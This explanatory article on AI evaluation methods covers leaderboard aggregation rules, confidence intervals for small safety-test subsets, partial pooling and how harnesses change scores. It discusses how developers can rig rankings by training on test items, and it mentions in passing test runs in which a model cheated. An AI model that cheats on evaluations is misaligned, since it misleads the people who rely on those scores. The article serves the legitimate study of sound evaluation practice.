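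Traceability can't replace a good choice of headline. A safety test's headline should include the worst subset and its count beside the pooled rate, so readers see them without opening anything. This takes one extra line in a test with four subsets. The count matters even more in a release with 350, because the worst result may be mostly bad luck.

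## Whether the averaging rule changes the ranking

Models A and B swap places when a tester switches from the pooled average to the subset average. Leaderboards that combine many tests also use other rules, and researchers have borrowed further rules from voting theory, treating tests as voters and models as candidates.

### Five rules and one set of scores

- The **arithmetic mean** is the average of a model's scores on all the tests.
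- The **normalised mean** is the same average after each test's scores have a common range, such as 0 to 1.
- The **median** is the middle score when the model's scores are in order.
- The **mean win rate** is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests.
- The **Kemeny consensus** is the order of models that has the fewest disagreements with the tests, counting one for each pair of models that a test puts the other way round.

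Here are four new invented models on three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean | Median | Average rank | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 85 | 60 | 78.3 | 85 | 2.00 | 6/9 |
| Q | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75.0 | 75 | 1.67 | 7/9 |
| R | 70 | 65 | 65 | 66.7 | 65 | 2.67 | 4/9 |
| S | 60 | 55 | 62 | 59.0 | 60 | 3.67 | 1/9 |

P ranks first by mean, median and Kemeny consensus, but Q has the highest win rate. P is first in the Kemeny consensus because the order P, Q, R, S has only three pairwise disagreements with the tests, all in test 3, while any order with Q first has at least four.

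Average rank also puts Q first, and it always agrees with mean win rate if there are no ties or missing scores. With n models, the one in place r on a test beats n − r of the other n − 1. Averaging over the tests gives

**mean win rate = (n − average rank) / (n − 1)**

so a better average rank always means a higher win rate. The Borda count, a voting method from 1781, gives a candidate n − r points from each voter and therefore produces the same order too.

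### How two weaker models change the winner

If the leaderboard had only P and Q, P would lead by 2/3 to 1/3 because it beats Q on two of the three tests. With R and S added, Q leads by 7/9 to 6/9, although no score of P or Q has changed. P's score of 60 on test 3 now gives it three defeats instead of one.

A normalised mean can have the same problem if the scale depends on which models are included. Suppose the evaluator gives the best model on each test a 1 and the worst a 0, and places the others proportionally between them. Q leads P by 0.78 to 0.67 when all four models are included, but P leads Q by 0.67 to 0.33 when only those two are. If the ends of the scale are fixed, say at 0 and 100, adding models doesn't change the existing scores.

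The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. One might want a rule that turns the tests' rankings into an overall ranking to meet five conditions:

- It always gives a consistent order, so that if P is above Q and Q is above R, then P is above R.
- It works for any combination of rankings.
- If every test puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
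- No single test dictates the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.

With at least two tests and three models, no rule can meet all five conditions. Mean win rate breaks the last one, which economists call the **independence of irrelevant alternatives**. Arrow's version of that condition keeps the list of models fixed, and mean win rate fails it too. For example, if R and S had scored below 60 on test 3, P would lead Q by 8/9 to 7/9, even though every test would order P and Q as before.

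The Kemeny consensus also violates the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses scores instead of rankings. But the mean requires ten points on one test to be worth as much as ten points on another, and often nobody can say whether they are.

### Why HELM switched rules

HELM, a set of open leaderboards from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has used both kinds of rule. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) chose mean win rate because their tests used different metrics, which they thought it dubious to average. They acknowledged that a win rate can't be interpreted on its own because it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

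*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) switched to a mean score in March 2025, citing that same dependence and the fact that small changes in scores can reverse ranks and so move the win rate a lot. In the example above, if P scored 66 instead of 60 on test 3, its mean would rise by only two points, but it would overtake both R and S on that test and take first place overall with a win rate of 8/9.

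The switch was probably easier by then because the new leaderboard had only five tests, and four of them measured accuracy. The fifth, WildBench, scores conversations from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues rescaled those scores to 0 to 1, since otherwise one WildBench point would have counted as much as 100 percentage points of accuracy.

The model with the highest mean still rarely led on individual tests. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first with 0.679, mainly because of its Omni-MATH score, but it led on none of the other tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on two of them, and a different model led on each of the rest. Claude ranked second overall with 0.674 and would have closed the gap by gaining 2.5 points on any one test, so a buyer who had no use for olympiad mathematics had little reason to follow the ranking. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* reports that the software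 went into maintenance mode in June 2026, so the mean may remain HELM's rule.

A leaderboard can also publish a win rate alongside a score based on the size of the errors. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, does this with a "skill score" that measures how much a model reduces error compared with a simple fixed method. The score is 1 minus the geometric mean, across tasks, of the model's error divided by the simple method's error. A model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another scores 0. The skill score reflects the size of each gain or loss, which the win rate ignores, and it doesn't change when new models are added.

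### How often the rules disagree

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, argue for the Kemeny consensus. It can be very slow to compute, because even ten models have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so they used the Borda count as an approximation. They compared it with the mean on three older language benchmarks, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 on XTREME, which means the two rules ordered between 4% and 9% of pairs differently. Both rules put the same system first on each benchmark, but the system that the mean ranked third on XTREME came sixth by the Borda count.

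Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, found far less agreement when they compared voting rules with the mean:

| Rule | What it rewards | Correlation with the mean, GLUE | Correlation with the mean, SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A good average rank | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Copeland | Beating many rivals on most tests | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Plurality | First places | 0.03 | −0.15 |
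| Minimax | Having no heavy defeat by any one rival | −0.05 | −0.50 |

Plurality and Minimax leave most systems tied, so they rank a whole leaderboard poorly and their low correlations aren't surprising. The Borda figures are harder to explain, because Colombo and colleagues got 0.92 on GLUE for what should be the same comparison. They had 105 systems and Rofin and colleagues had 30, which may explain some of the difference but hardly all of it. Both studies do find that the system ranked first by the mean also ranks first under the Borda count.

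On SuperGLUE, whether AI systems had overtaken people depended on the rule used to combine task scores. The leaderboard's human baseline came fourth on the mean, less than a point behind the leading system, but first under both the Copeland and Plurality rules.

Rofin and colleagues also measured how often adding a system changed the order of those already ranked. They started with two random GLUE systems and added the rest one at a time. On average, the order changed about eight times with the Borda count and three times with Copeland, and it never changed with the mean.

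The rankings differ most when they are based on scores for individual texts. Colombo and colleagues ranked systems on nine datasets of machine-written summaries, translations, dialogue and image captions, using the mean, a Borda count over all texts and metrics at once, and a two-stage Borda count. The three methods produced three different winners on eight of the nine datasets. The scores came from several automatic metrics with different scales, which is where a plain mean is least defensible. Rankings should differ less on a leaderboard where every test gives a percentage.

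### How many tests a developer has to rig

A developer can raise a model's rank by training it on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated the smallest number of tests a developer would need to target to put each model first under each rule. They took real leaderboards and gave one model at a time a perfect score on some of the tests, leaving all other scores unchanged.

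One leaderboard was HELM's for MMLU, which covered 22 models on 57 subjects. The other covered 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The comparison also included **pairwise majority**, which ranks one model above another if it does better on most tests. The table gives the number of tests needed for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
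|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A hypothetical example shows why the mean score is much easier to rig than the average share of rivals beaten. Suppose a model scores 60% on all 57 subjects and the leader averages 75%. The model is 57 × 15 = 855 points behind, and each perfect score adds 40 points, so it can catch up by rigging 22 subjects. Now suppose the ranking uses the share of rivals beaten, and the same model beats half its rivals on every subject while the leader beats 95%. A perfect score raises the model's share on a subject from 50% to at most 100%, so it has to rig about 50 subjects to catch up.

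This is a real advantage of mean win rate for the median model, but a developer is more likely to cheat when its model is already close to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place by rigging at most five tasks under mean win rate, compared with 0.33% under pairwise majority and 0.98% under the mean. On MMLU, the figures were 5% for both mean win rate and pairwise majority and 14% for the mean, but they are very uncertain because there were only 22 models. Gordienko and colleagues point out that their assumptions favour the cheat, since leaked questions may raise a score by less than assumed and may damage performance elsewhere.

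They also prove that, under mean win rate, probably no efficient method always finds the set of tests that takes the least effort to rig. This gives little protection in practice, because standard software solved the problem for both leaderboards.

Their calculation covers only one kind of manipulation, and mean win rate is unusually vulnerable to another. Q's developer could raise its rank without cheating on any question by releasing R and S as smaller versions of Q. R and S lose to Q on every test, but adding them to the comparison moves Q past P.

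The choice of tests can also decide the winner under an otherwise robust rule. Rofin and colleagues looked for weights that would leave a SuperGLUE system unbeaten in head-to-head comparisons, and found them for 10 of the 22 systems. Google's T5 ranks first when two of the tests each get half the weight. A launch announcement that reports only those two tests has the same effect, but readers don't see the weights.

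### When a consistent ranking is possible

Pairwise majority isn't vulnerable to new entrants, since the order of two models depends only on their own results. It can, however, go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from MMLU's formal logic questions, where three metrics take the place of the tests:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
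|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so no model beats both of the others. A search found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Average rank avoids cycles, but adding a model can again change the order of the models already being compared. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third to fifth when Llama 2 was added, even though Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison. Similar swaps were possible in 44 subjects.

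Arrow's theorem requires a rule to cope with every possible combination of rankings, and real metrics don't produce every combination. The paper describes three patterns, any of which guarantees that pairwise majority gives a consistent order (the first two also need an odd number of metrics):

- *Single-peaked*: the models fit on a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric has one best model and ranks the others lower the further they are from it.
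- *Group-separable*: any set of models splits into two groups, and every metric puts one group entirely above the other, though metrics may differ on which.
- *Near-consensus*: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

These patterns were common on MMLU. Across many small sets of models and metrics, pairwise majority gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. This is compatible with the 51 subjects with cycles, because a subject is counted if even one trio of models forms a cycle.

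The result depended heavily on what the metrics measured. With three accuracy metrics the order was always consistent, but with one accuracy metric, time and length, it was consistent only 81% of the time. The four accuracy metrics were all variants of checking whether an answer matches the key, so they were almost bound to give similar rankings, and combining them added less than combining accuracy with time and length.

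If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. That seems more honest than forcing an order onto results that don't have one. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Forty gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist.

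### Model A under every rule

The averaging rule matters when the leading models are good at different things, when the metrics have different scales, or when a reader is choosing between models in the middle of the table. It hardly matters if one model leads on every test, because all of these rules put that model first.

Whether a rule exposes a failure is a separate question. We can check this with models A and B from the invented safety test, treating each of the four subsets as a test. A fails 1%, 2%, 5% and 60% of the items in the four subsets, and B fails 5% in each.

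| Rule | A | B | Ranked safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset average (the arithmetic mean) | 17% | 5% | B |
| Median failure rate | 3.5% | 5% | A |
| Mean win rate (a tie counts as half) | 62.5% | 37.5% | A |
| Pairwise majority and Kemeny consensus | 2 wins | 1 win | A |
| Fewest last places | 1 | 2 | A |

Only the arithmetic mean puts B ahead. Rofin and colleagues recommend counting last places to users who want few weak results. Even that rule puts A ahead, because B comes last in two subsets, by a few points each, while A comes last in one, by 55 points. If A failed all 20 items in subset 4, its subset average would rise to 27%, and nothing else in the table would change.

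Real models can benefit in the same way. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) combined eight automatic metrics into one score per response and compared models on 5,000 prompts. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, had the worst tail averages and looked the riskiest. It came close to last in every ranking except mean win rate, which put it sixth. Some of the other rankings also gave no special weight to the worst responses, so the main problem with mean win rate here is probably that it doesn't measure how badly a model loses.

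The way missing results are scored can also hide failures. When a model crashes or runs out of time on a fev-bench task, Shchur and colleagues give it the simple method's error. This keeps the table complete, but a model that would have done worse than the simple method gets a better score by crashing than by finishing.

A's weakness shows up in the arithmetic mean only because the test has so few subsets. If subset 4 were one of 350, its 60% failure rate would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the average.

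## Whether a bad result in a small subset is real

A full breakdown would list subset 4's 60% failure rate no matter how many subsets a release has, but readers would have to decide how far to trust a rate based on 20 items. Failures in small subsets are the easiest to miss in an average, but a high failure rate there is also the most likely to be due to chance.

### What 20 items can show

An evaluator calculates a **95% confidence interval** with a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true rate 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for failure rates. If a model fails a share p of n items, the ends of the interval are

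**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

where z is 1.96. The most common alternative is the normal approximation, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n).

| | Failures | Wilson interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, subset 4 | 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% | 39% to 81% |
| Model B, subset 4 | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% | −5% to 15% |
| A model with no failures | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% | 0% to 0% |
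| Model A, all items | 27 of 1,000 | 1.9% to 3.9% | 1.7% to 3.7% |

A is clearly worse than B on subset 4, since the low end of A's interval is above the high end of B's. But B's 5% is weak evidence that B is safe there, because a model that fails one request in five could easily get the same result.

The normal approximation gives B a negative failure rate, which is impossible, and implies that 20 successes in a row prove a 100% success rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, and 20 isn't many. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both faults in results from a real 20-question benchmark of tool use in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They also simulated 80,000 sets of results with known success rates. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5%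 of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one did much better.

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't give a minimum number of items for the approximation to be safe. They also argue that evaluators must treat each subset separately, so A's other 980 items don't make the approximation safe for subset 4. Some subsets have far fewer than 20 items. When they wrote, FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

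### The worst of a hundred subsets

The more subsets a tester covers, the more likely it is that at least one will look bad by chance. If the true failure rate is 5%, a 20-item subset has a 1.6% chance of four or more failures, which is a measured failure rate of at least 20%. With 100 such subsets, the chance that at least one does this badly is 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰, or about 80%.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) illustrates it with a programme for premature babies that ran at eight sites. If the programme had no effect anywhere, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 tests, the chance would be 64%.

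The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For one subset, four failures in 20 are enough to reject a true failure rate of 5%. For 100 subsets, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, which requires six failures. This makes real problems easier to miss. If one subset had a true failure rate of 20%, the chance of detecting it would drop from 59% to 20%.

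A milder correction limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. In the example from Gelman and colleagues, seven of the eight sites showed an effect without correction, five with Bonferroni, and six with the milder method.

Comparing several AI models adds more tests. Four models make six pairs, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) puts the chance of at least one false difference at up to 26% if the tests are independent, and about 19% in a simulation. Comparing each pair on 100 subsets would take 600 tests, and about 30 would show a "significant" difference even if the models were identical. Corrections for this are easy to apply with *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models. According to its documentation, all its methods are decades old.

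Model A's result remains statistically significant after any of these corrections. If its true failure rate on subset 4 were 5%, the chance of 12 or more failures in 20 independent items would be about one in 50 billion.

Most real cases are less clear. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examined whether a content-moderation system flags harmless items more often in some languages than others. The system flagged 2 of 12 harmless items whose language a program couldn't identify, and 4 of 46 harmless items in English. The gap is eight percentage points, but the Wilson interval for 2 of 12 runs from about 5% to 45%, and the difference wasn't significant even without a correction.

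The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the system treats the two groups equally. In a simulation, the test detected a gap of the observed size only about 11% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true rate in the smaller group would have needed to be around 45% to 50%. A fairness report that said "no significant difference" without giving the counts would be almost as misleading as one that announced an eight-point gap.

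### These questions or questions like them

An evaluator could rerun subset 4's prompts to get more data. Suppose A gets each of the 20 prompts five times and fails the same 12 every time. The evaluator can now be nearly certain that A fails 60% of these 20 prompts, but is as uncertain as before about other requests of the same kind, because the reruns added no new prompts.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) makes this distinction precise by separating **benchmark accuracy**, performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from **generalized accuracy**, performance on all the questions that might have been in it. Generalized accuracy is usually what matters for safety, since people who misuse a model won't limit themselves to the prompts in a test.

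The report estimates generalized accuracy with a **generalized linear mixed model**. In a simple version,

**log-odds of a correct answer = the AI model's ability + the question's easiness**

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of success. The statistical model treats the questions as a random sample and assumes that their easiness follows a bell curve. The model resembles the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to single questions.

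Keller and colleagues applied the mixed model to 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, shows that different methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA Diamond but intervals of different widths. Intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, so two models could differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on similar questions in general. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

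The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, but a subset of 20 provides little data for doing so.

An evaluator can also use a mixed model to tell whether they need more runs or more questions. The AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and spotting logical fallacies. Their performance on the tables varied less from run to run than on the fallacies, but more from question to question. More runs would therefore help less on the tables.

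Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula behind this. With n questions and K runs of each,

**variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n**

Extra runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, but even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two thirds. Extra runs can help even less with AI agents. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on four AI models 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time.

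### Questions that belong together

All these calculations go wrong if an evaluator treats related questions as independent. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss most of them. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends **clustered standard errors**, which add a term for questions in the same group:

**clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)**

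Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If the model tends to pass or fail the questions in a group together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column shows how many independent questions would be equally informative, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the increase.

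| | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |

Clustering could change the conclusion about model A. Suppose the 20 prompts in subset 4 are really five scenarios, each in four wordings, and that A either fails all four wordings or passes them all. Then A has failed three of five scenarios, and the Wilson interval widens to between 23% and 88%. If A's true failure rate were 5%, the chance of a result this bad would rise from one in 50 billion to about one in 860. In a release with 100 such subsets, the chance that at least one would look this bad is about 11%. A reader who sees "12 of 20" therefore needs to know how many different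 scenarios the 20 prompts contain.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors were also unreliable with few questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave correct intervals at every sample size.

### Partial pooling

Corrections for multiple comparisons require stronger evidence that a subset's result is real, without changing its estimated rate. **Partial pooling** moves each subset's estimate towards the overall rate. Small subsets move furthest because their own data are least reliable.

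Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling often makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. They doubt that a true difference is ever exactly zero, so they worry less about reporting a difference where none exists than about getting its direction or size wrong. Small groups produce the most exaggerated estimates, and partial pooling moves those estimates toward the overall average.

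In its simplest form, partial pooling adds imaginary items to every subset. If f is the number of failures in n items, and the evaluator adds m items with a failure rate r₀,

**estimate = (f + m × r₀) / (n + m)**

The added items represent the *prior*, which is what the evaluator assumed before seeing the subset's data. If the prior is 20 items with a 3% failure rate, subset 4's estimated failure rate is (12 + 0.6) / 40 = 31.5%.

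| Model A | Raw failure rate | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Subset 1 (700 items) | 1% | 1.1% |
| Subset 2 (200 items) | 2% | 2.1% |
| Subset 3 (80 items) | 5% | 4.6% |
| Subset 4 (20 items) | 60% | 31.5% |

Pooling helps protect against noise. If a subset with a true failure rate of 3% happened to show four failures in 20, pooling would reduce the estimate from 20% to 11.5%.

But if A really fails 60% of requests like those in subset 4, the pooled estimate is barely half the true rate. Its 95% interval, which runs from about 18% to 46%, doesn't include the true rate.

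A hierarchical model usually estimates the strength of the prior from how much the subsets differ. If most subsets have similar rates, it pulls outliers more strongly toward the overall rate. The next table shows how this affects estimates for small subsets when the overall rate is 3%.

| Typical spread of true rates between subsets | Prior is worth | 4 failures in 20 becomes | 12 failures in 20 becomes |
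|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 points | 20 items | 11.5% | 31.5% |
| 1.2 points | 200 items | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 points | 1,000 items | 3.3% | 4.1% |

Pooling therefore best hides the failure of an AI model that is safe in almost every setting and dangerous in one. In the last row, a subset with 12 failures in 20 would look unremarkable.

The evaluator can avoid much of this shrinkage in extreme results by using a prior that allows for outliers. Suppose the prior gives each subset a 95% chance of resembling the others, as in the 20-item prior, and a 5% chance of having a failure rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. A subset with four failures in 20 then has an estimated failure rate of 13%, well below the observed 20%. A subset with 12 failures in 20 has an estimated rate of 59%, close to the observed 60%. Safety evaluators who use partial pooling should probably choose a prior of this kind.

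### What hierarchical models have been shown to do

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's software for hierarchical Bayesian models, applies partial pooling to runs, questions, subsets and AI models at once. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for tests with fewer than 20 results each and claim that it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. *DEPART* (2026) uses similar methods to compare languages, and many of the language and benchmark combinations in its data have only one result.

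The evidence for HiBayES on small subsets is weaker than these claims suggest. Its main comparison of two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each. In the paper, HiBayES and conventional t-tests find the same two differences, although the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that HiBayES found no meaningful differences where t-tests found significant ones. On DS-1000, a coding test, the HiBayES intervals are 34% to 40% for one AI model and 47% to 53% for the other. Partial pooling barely changes estimates based on 1,000 questions, so this example doesn't show how it would affect an estimate based on 20.

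The prior in that example would be a poor choice for model A. It puts the typical difference between subsets at only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but failure rates of 3% and 60% are 3.9 apart on that scale. Thousands of questions can outweigh such a prior, but 20 probably can't. Luettgau and colleagues answer the general complaint that priors are subjective by saying that they state theirs openly, so others can criticise them. That is a fair answer for statisticians, but few readers of a system card would notice a badly chosen prior.

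They treat two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is also risky with small subsets, because having little data can make an interval wide enough to contain the other. B's interval for subset 4 is 1% to 24%, and its interval for all 1,000 items is 3.8% to 6.5%. By this rule, B performs equally well on subset 4 and overall, even though its failure rate on subset 4 could be 20%.

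### Counts, advance plans and fresh items

A developer can print the raw count beside the pooled estimate, as in "12 of 20 failed (39% to 78%); partially pooled estimate 31.5%", so that readers who dislike the prior can ignore the pooled estimate. However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for small samples, raises the possibility that people would ignore even well-calculated uncertainty when they make decisions, but does not test it.

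Burnell and colleagues recommend naming the important subsets before the test, which reduces the number of comparisons. A developer might choose five, including biological weapons and self-harm, and correct for five tests instead of 100. Finding weak subsets that nobody named would still require the search methods described earlier.

A retest on fresh items works better than either. The table compares four rules for flagging a subset, again using 100 subsets of 20 items each. The true failure rate is 5% in every subset, except that one may have a rate of 20%.

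| Flag a subset if it has | Chance of any false alarm if all true rates are 5% | Chance of catching the 20% subset |
|---|---|---|
| at least 4 failures | 80% | 59% |
| at least 6 failures (Bonferroni) | 3% | 20% |
| at least 5 failures, and is one of five named in advance | 1% | 37% if named, otherwise none |
| at least 4 failures, then at least 6 in 50 fresh items | 6% | 56% |

The retest keeps nearly all the detection power of the loosest rule and removes most of its false alarms. On average, chance alone would trigger a retest in fewer than two of the 100 subsets, which would take about 80 extra items, compared with 5,000 for adding 50 items to every subset.

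The published failure rate should then come from the new items alone. The evaluator chose the subset because its first result was bad, so that result probably exaggerates the problem. If A failed 30 of 50 new requests, the estimate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to between 46% and 72%, and the way the subset was chosen could not explain the high rate.

The new items have to be new scenarios of the same kind, because rewording the old ones would repeat the clustering problem. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so 50 could easily cost more than $10,000. Sometimes adding scenarios isn't possible, as with the content-moderation test, which used a fixed public dataset. A developer who can't retest can still publish the count and interval and label the weakness "not retested".

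Fresh items also matter when testing a fix. If A's developer trained the model to refuse the 12 prompts it had failed and then reran subset 4, the failure rate could fall to zero even if the model still complied with similar requests.

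## Which setting and which runs the headline number comes from

Model A failed 12 of 20 items in a single setting, with one harness, safeguards on and one run per item. A different prompt, a higher limit on answer length or another company's servers might have changed the count. A developer with results in 20 settings could lead with the one where its model does best, the one most customers use, or a standard one that testers apply to every model. It also has to decide what to do with runs that crashed or timed out, and runs in which the model cheated.

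### How much the setup changes a score

Epoch AI compared how four popular test programs run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The programs word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant with so few questions, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

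Larger effects came from the harness and from the interface through which a program sends requests to the model:

| What changed | Benchmark | Model | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss | 6 points (not significant) |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | up to 11 points |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15 points |
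| Interface | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's models | up to 3 points, according to OpenAI |
| Interface | tau-bench (customer service) | MiniMax's model | 23 points, according to MiniMax |

The harness matters so much on SWE-bench Verified because the model works as an agent, and the harness determines which tools it has. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe finding two scores on this benchmark, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon trying to decide which to cite and gave up. The two reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed versions in the meantime.

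An open model's score also depends on which company runs it. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers, and every model's results varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, and others cut answers short. One ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Providers had more trouble with a newer model than with an established one, so an open model's earliest scores may be its least reliable.

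### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules by playing, and it scores higher if it takes few actions compared with people. The benchmark comes from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, whose original harness was deliberately basic. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

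OpenAI objected to this in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which means continuing a long conversation from a summary of it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in ChatGPT and Codex.

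When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six effort levels:

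| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, at about $17,000 to $23,000 a run compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness. Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness and by about three on the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. So "GPT-6 Astra (max)" doesn't identify a setting unless the harness is named as well.

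OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, which gives a gain of 92 points. When both models ran on the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, so Astra would have looked impressive without the misleading comparison.

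### Best, typical or standard

The main argument for a standard setting is that it keeps differences in harnesses from causing differences between models' scores. ARC Prize also worries about harnesses that contain human insight. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the high score apparently came from the insight of the people who built the harness.

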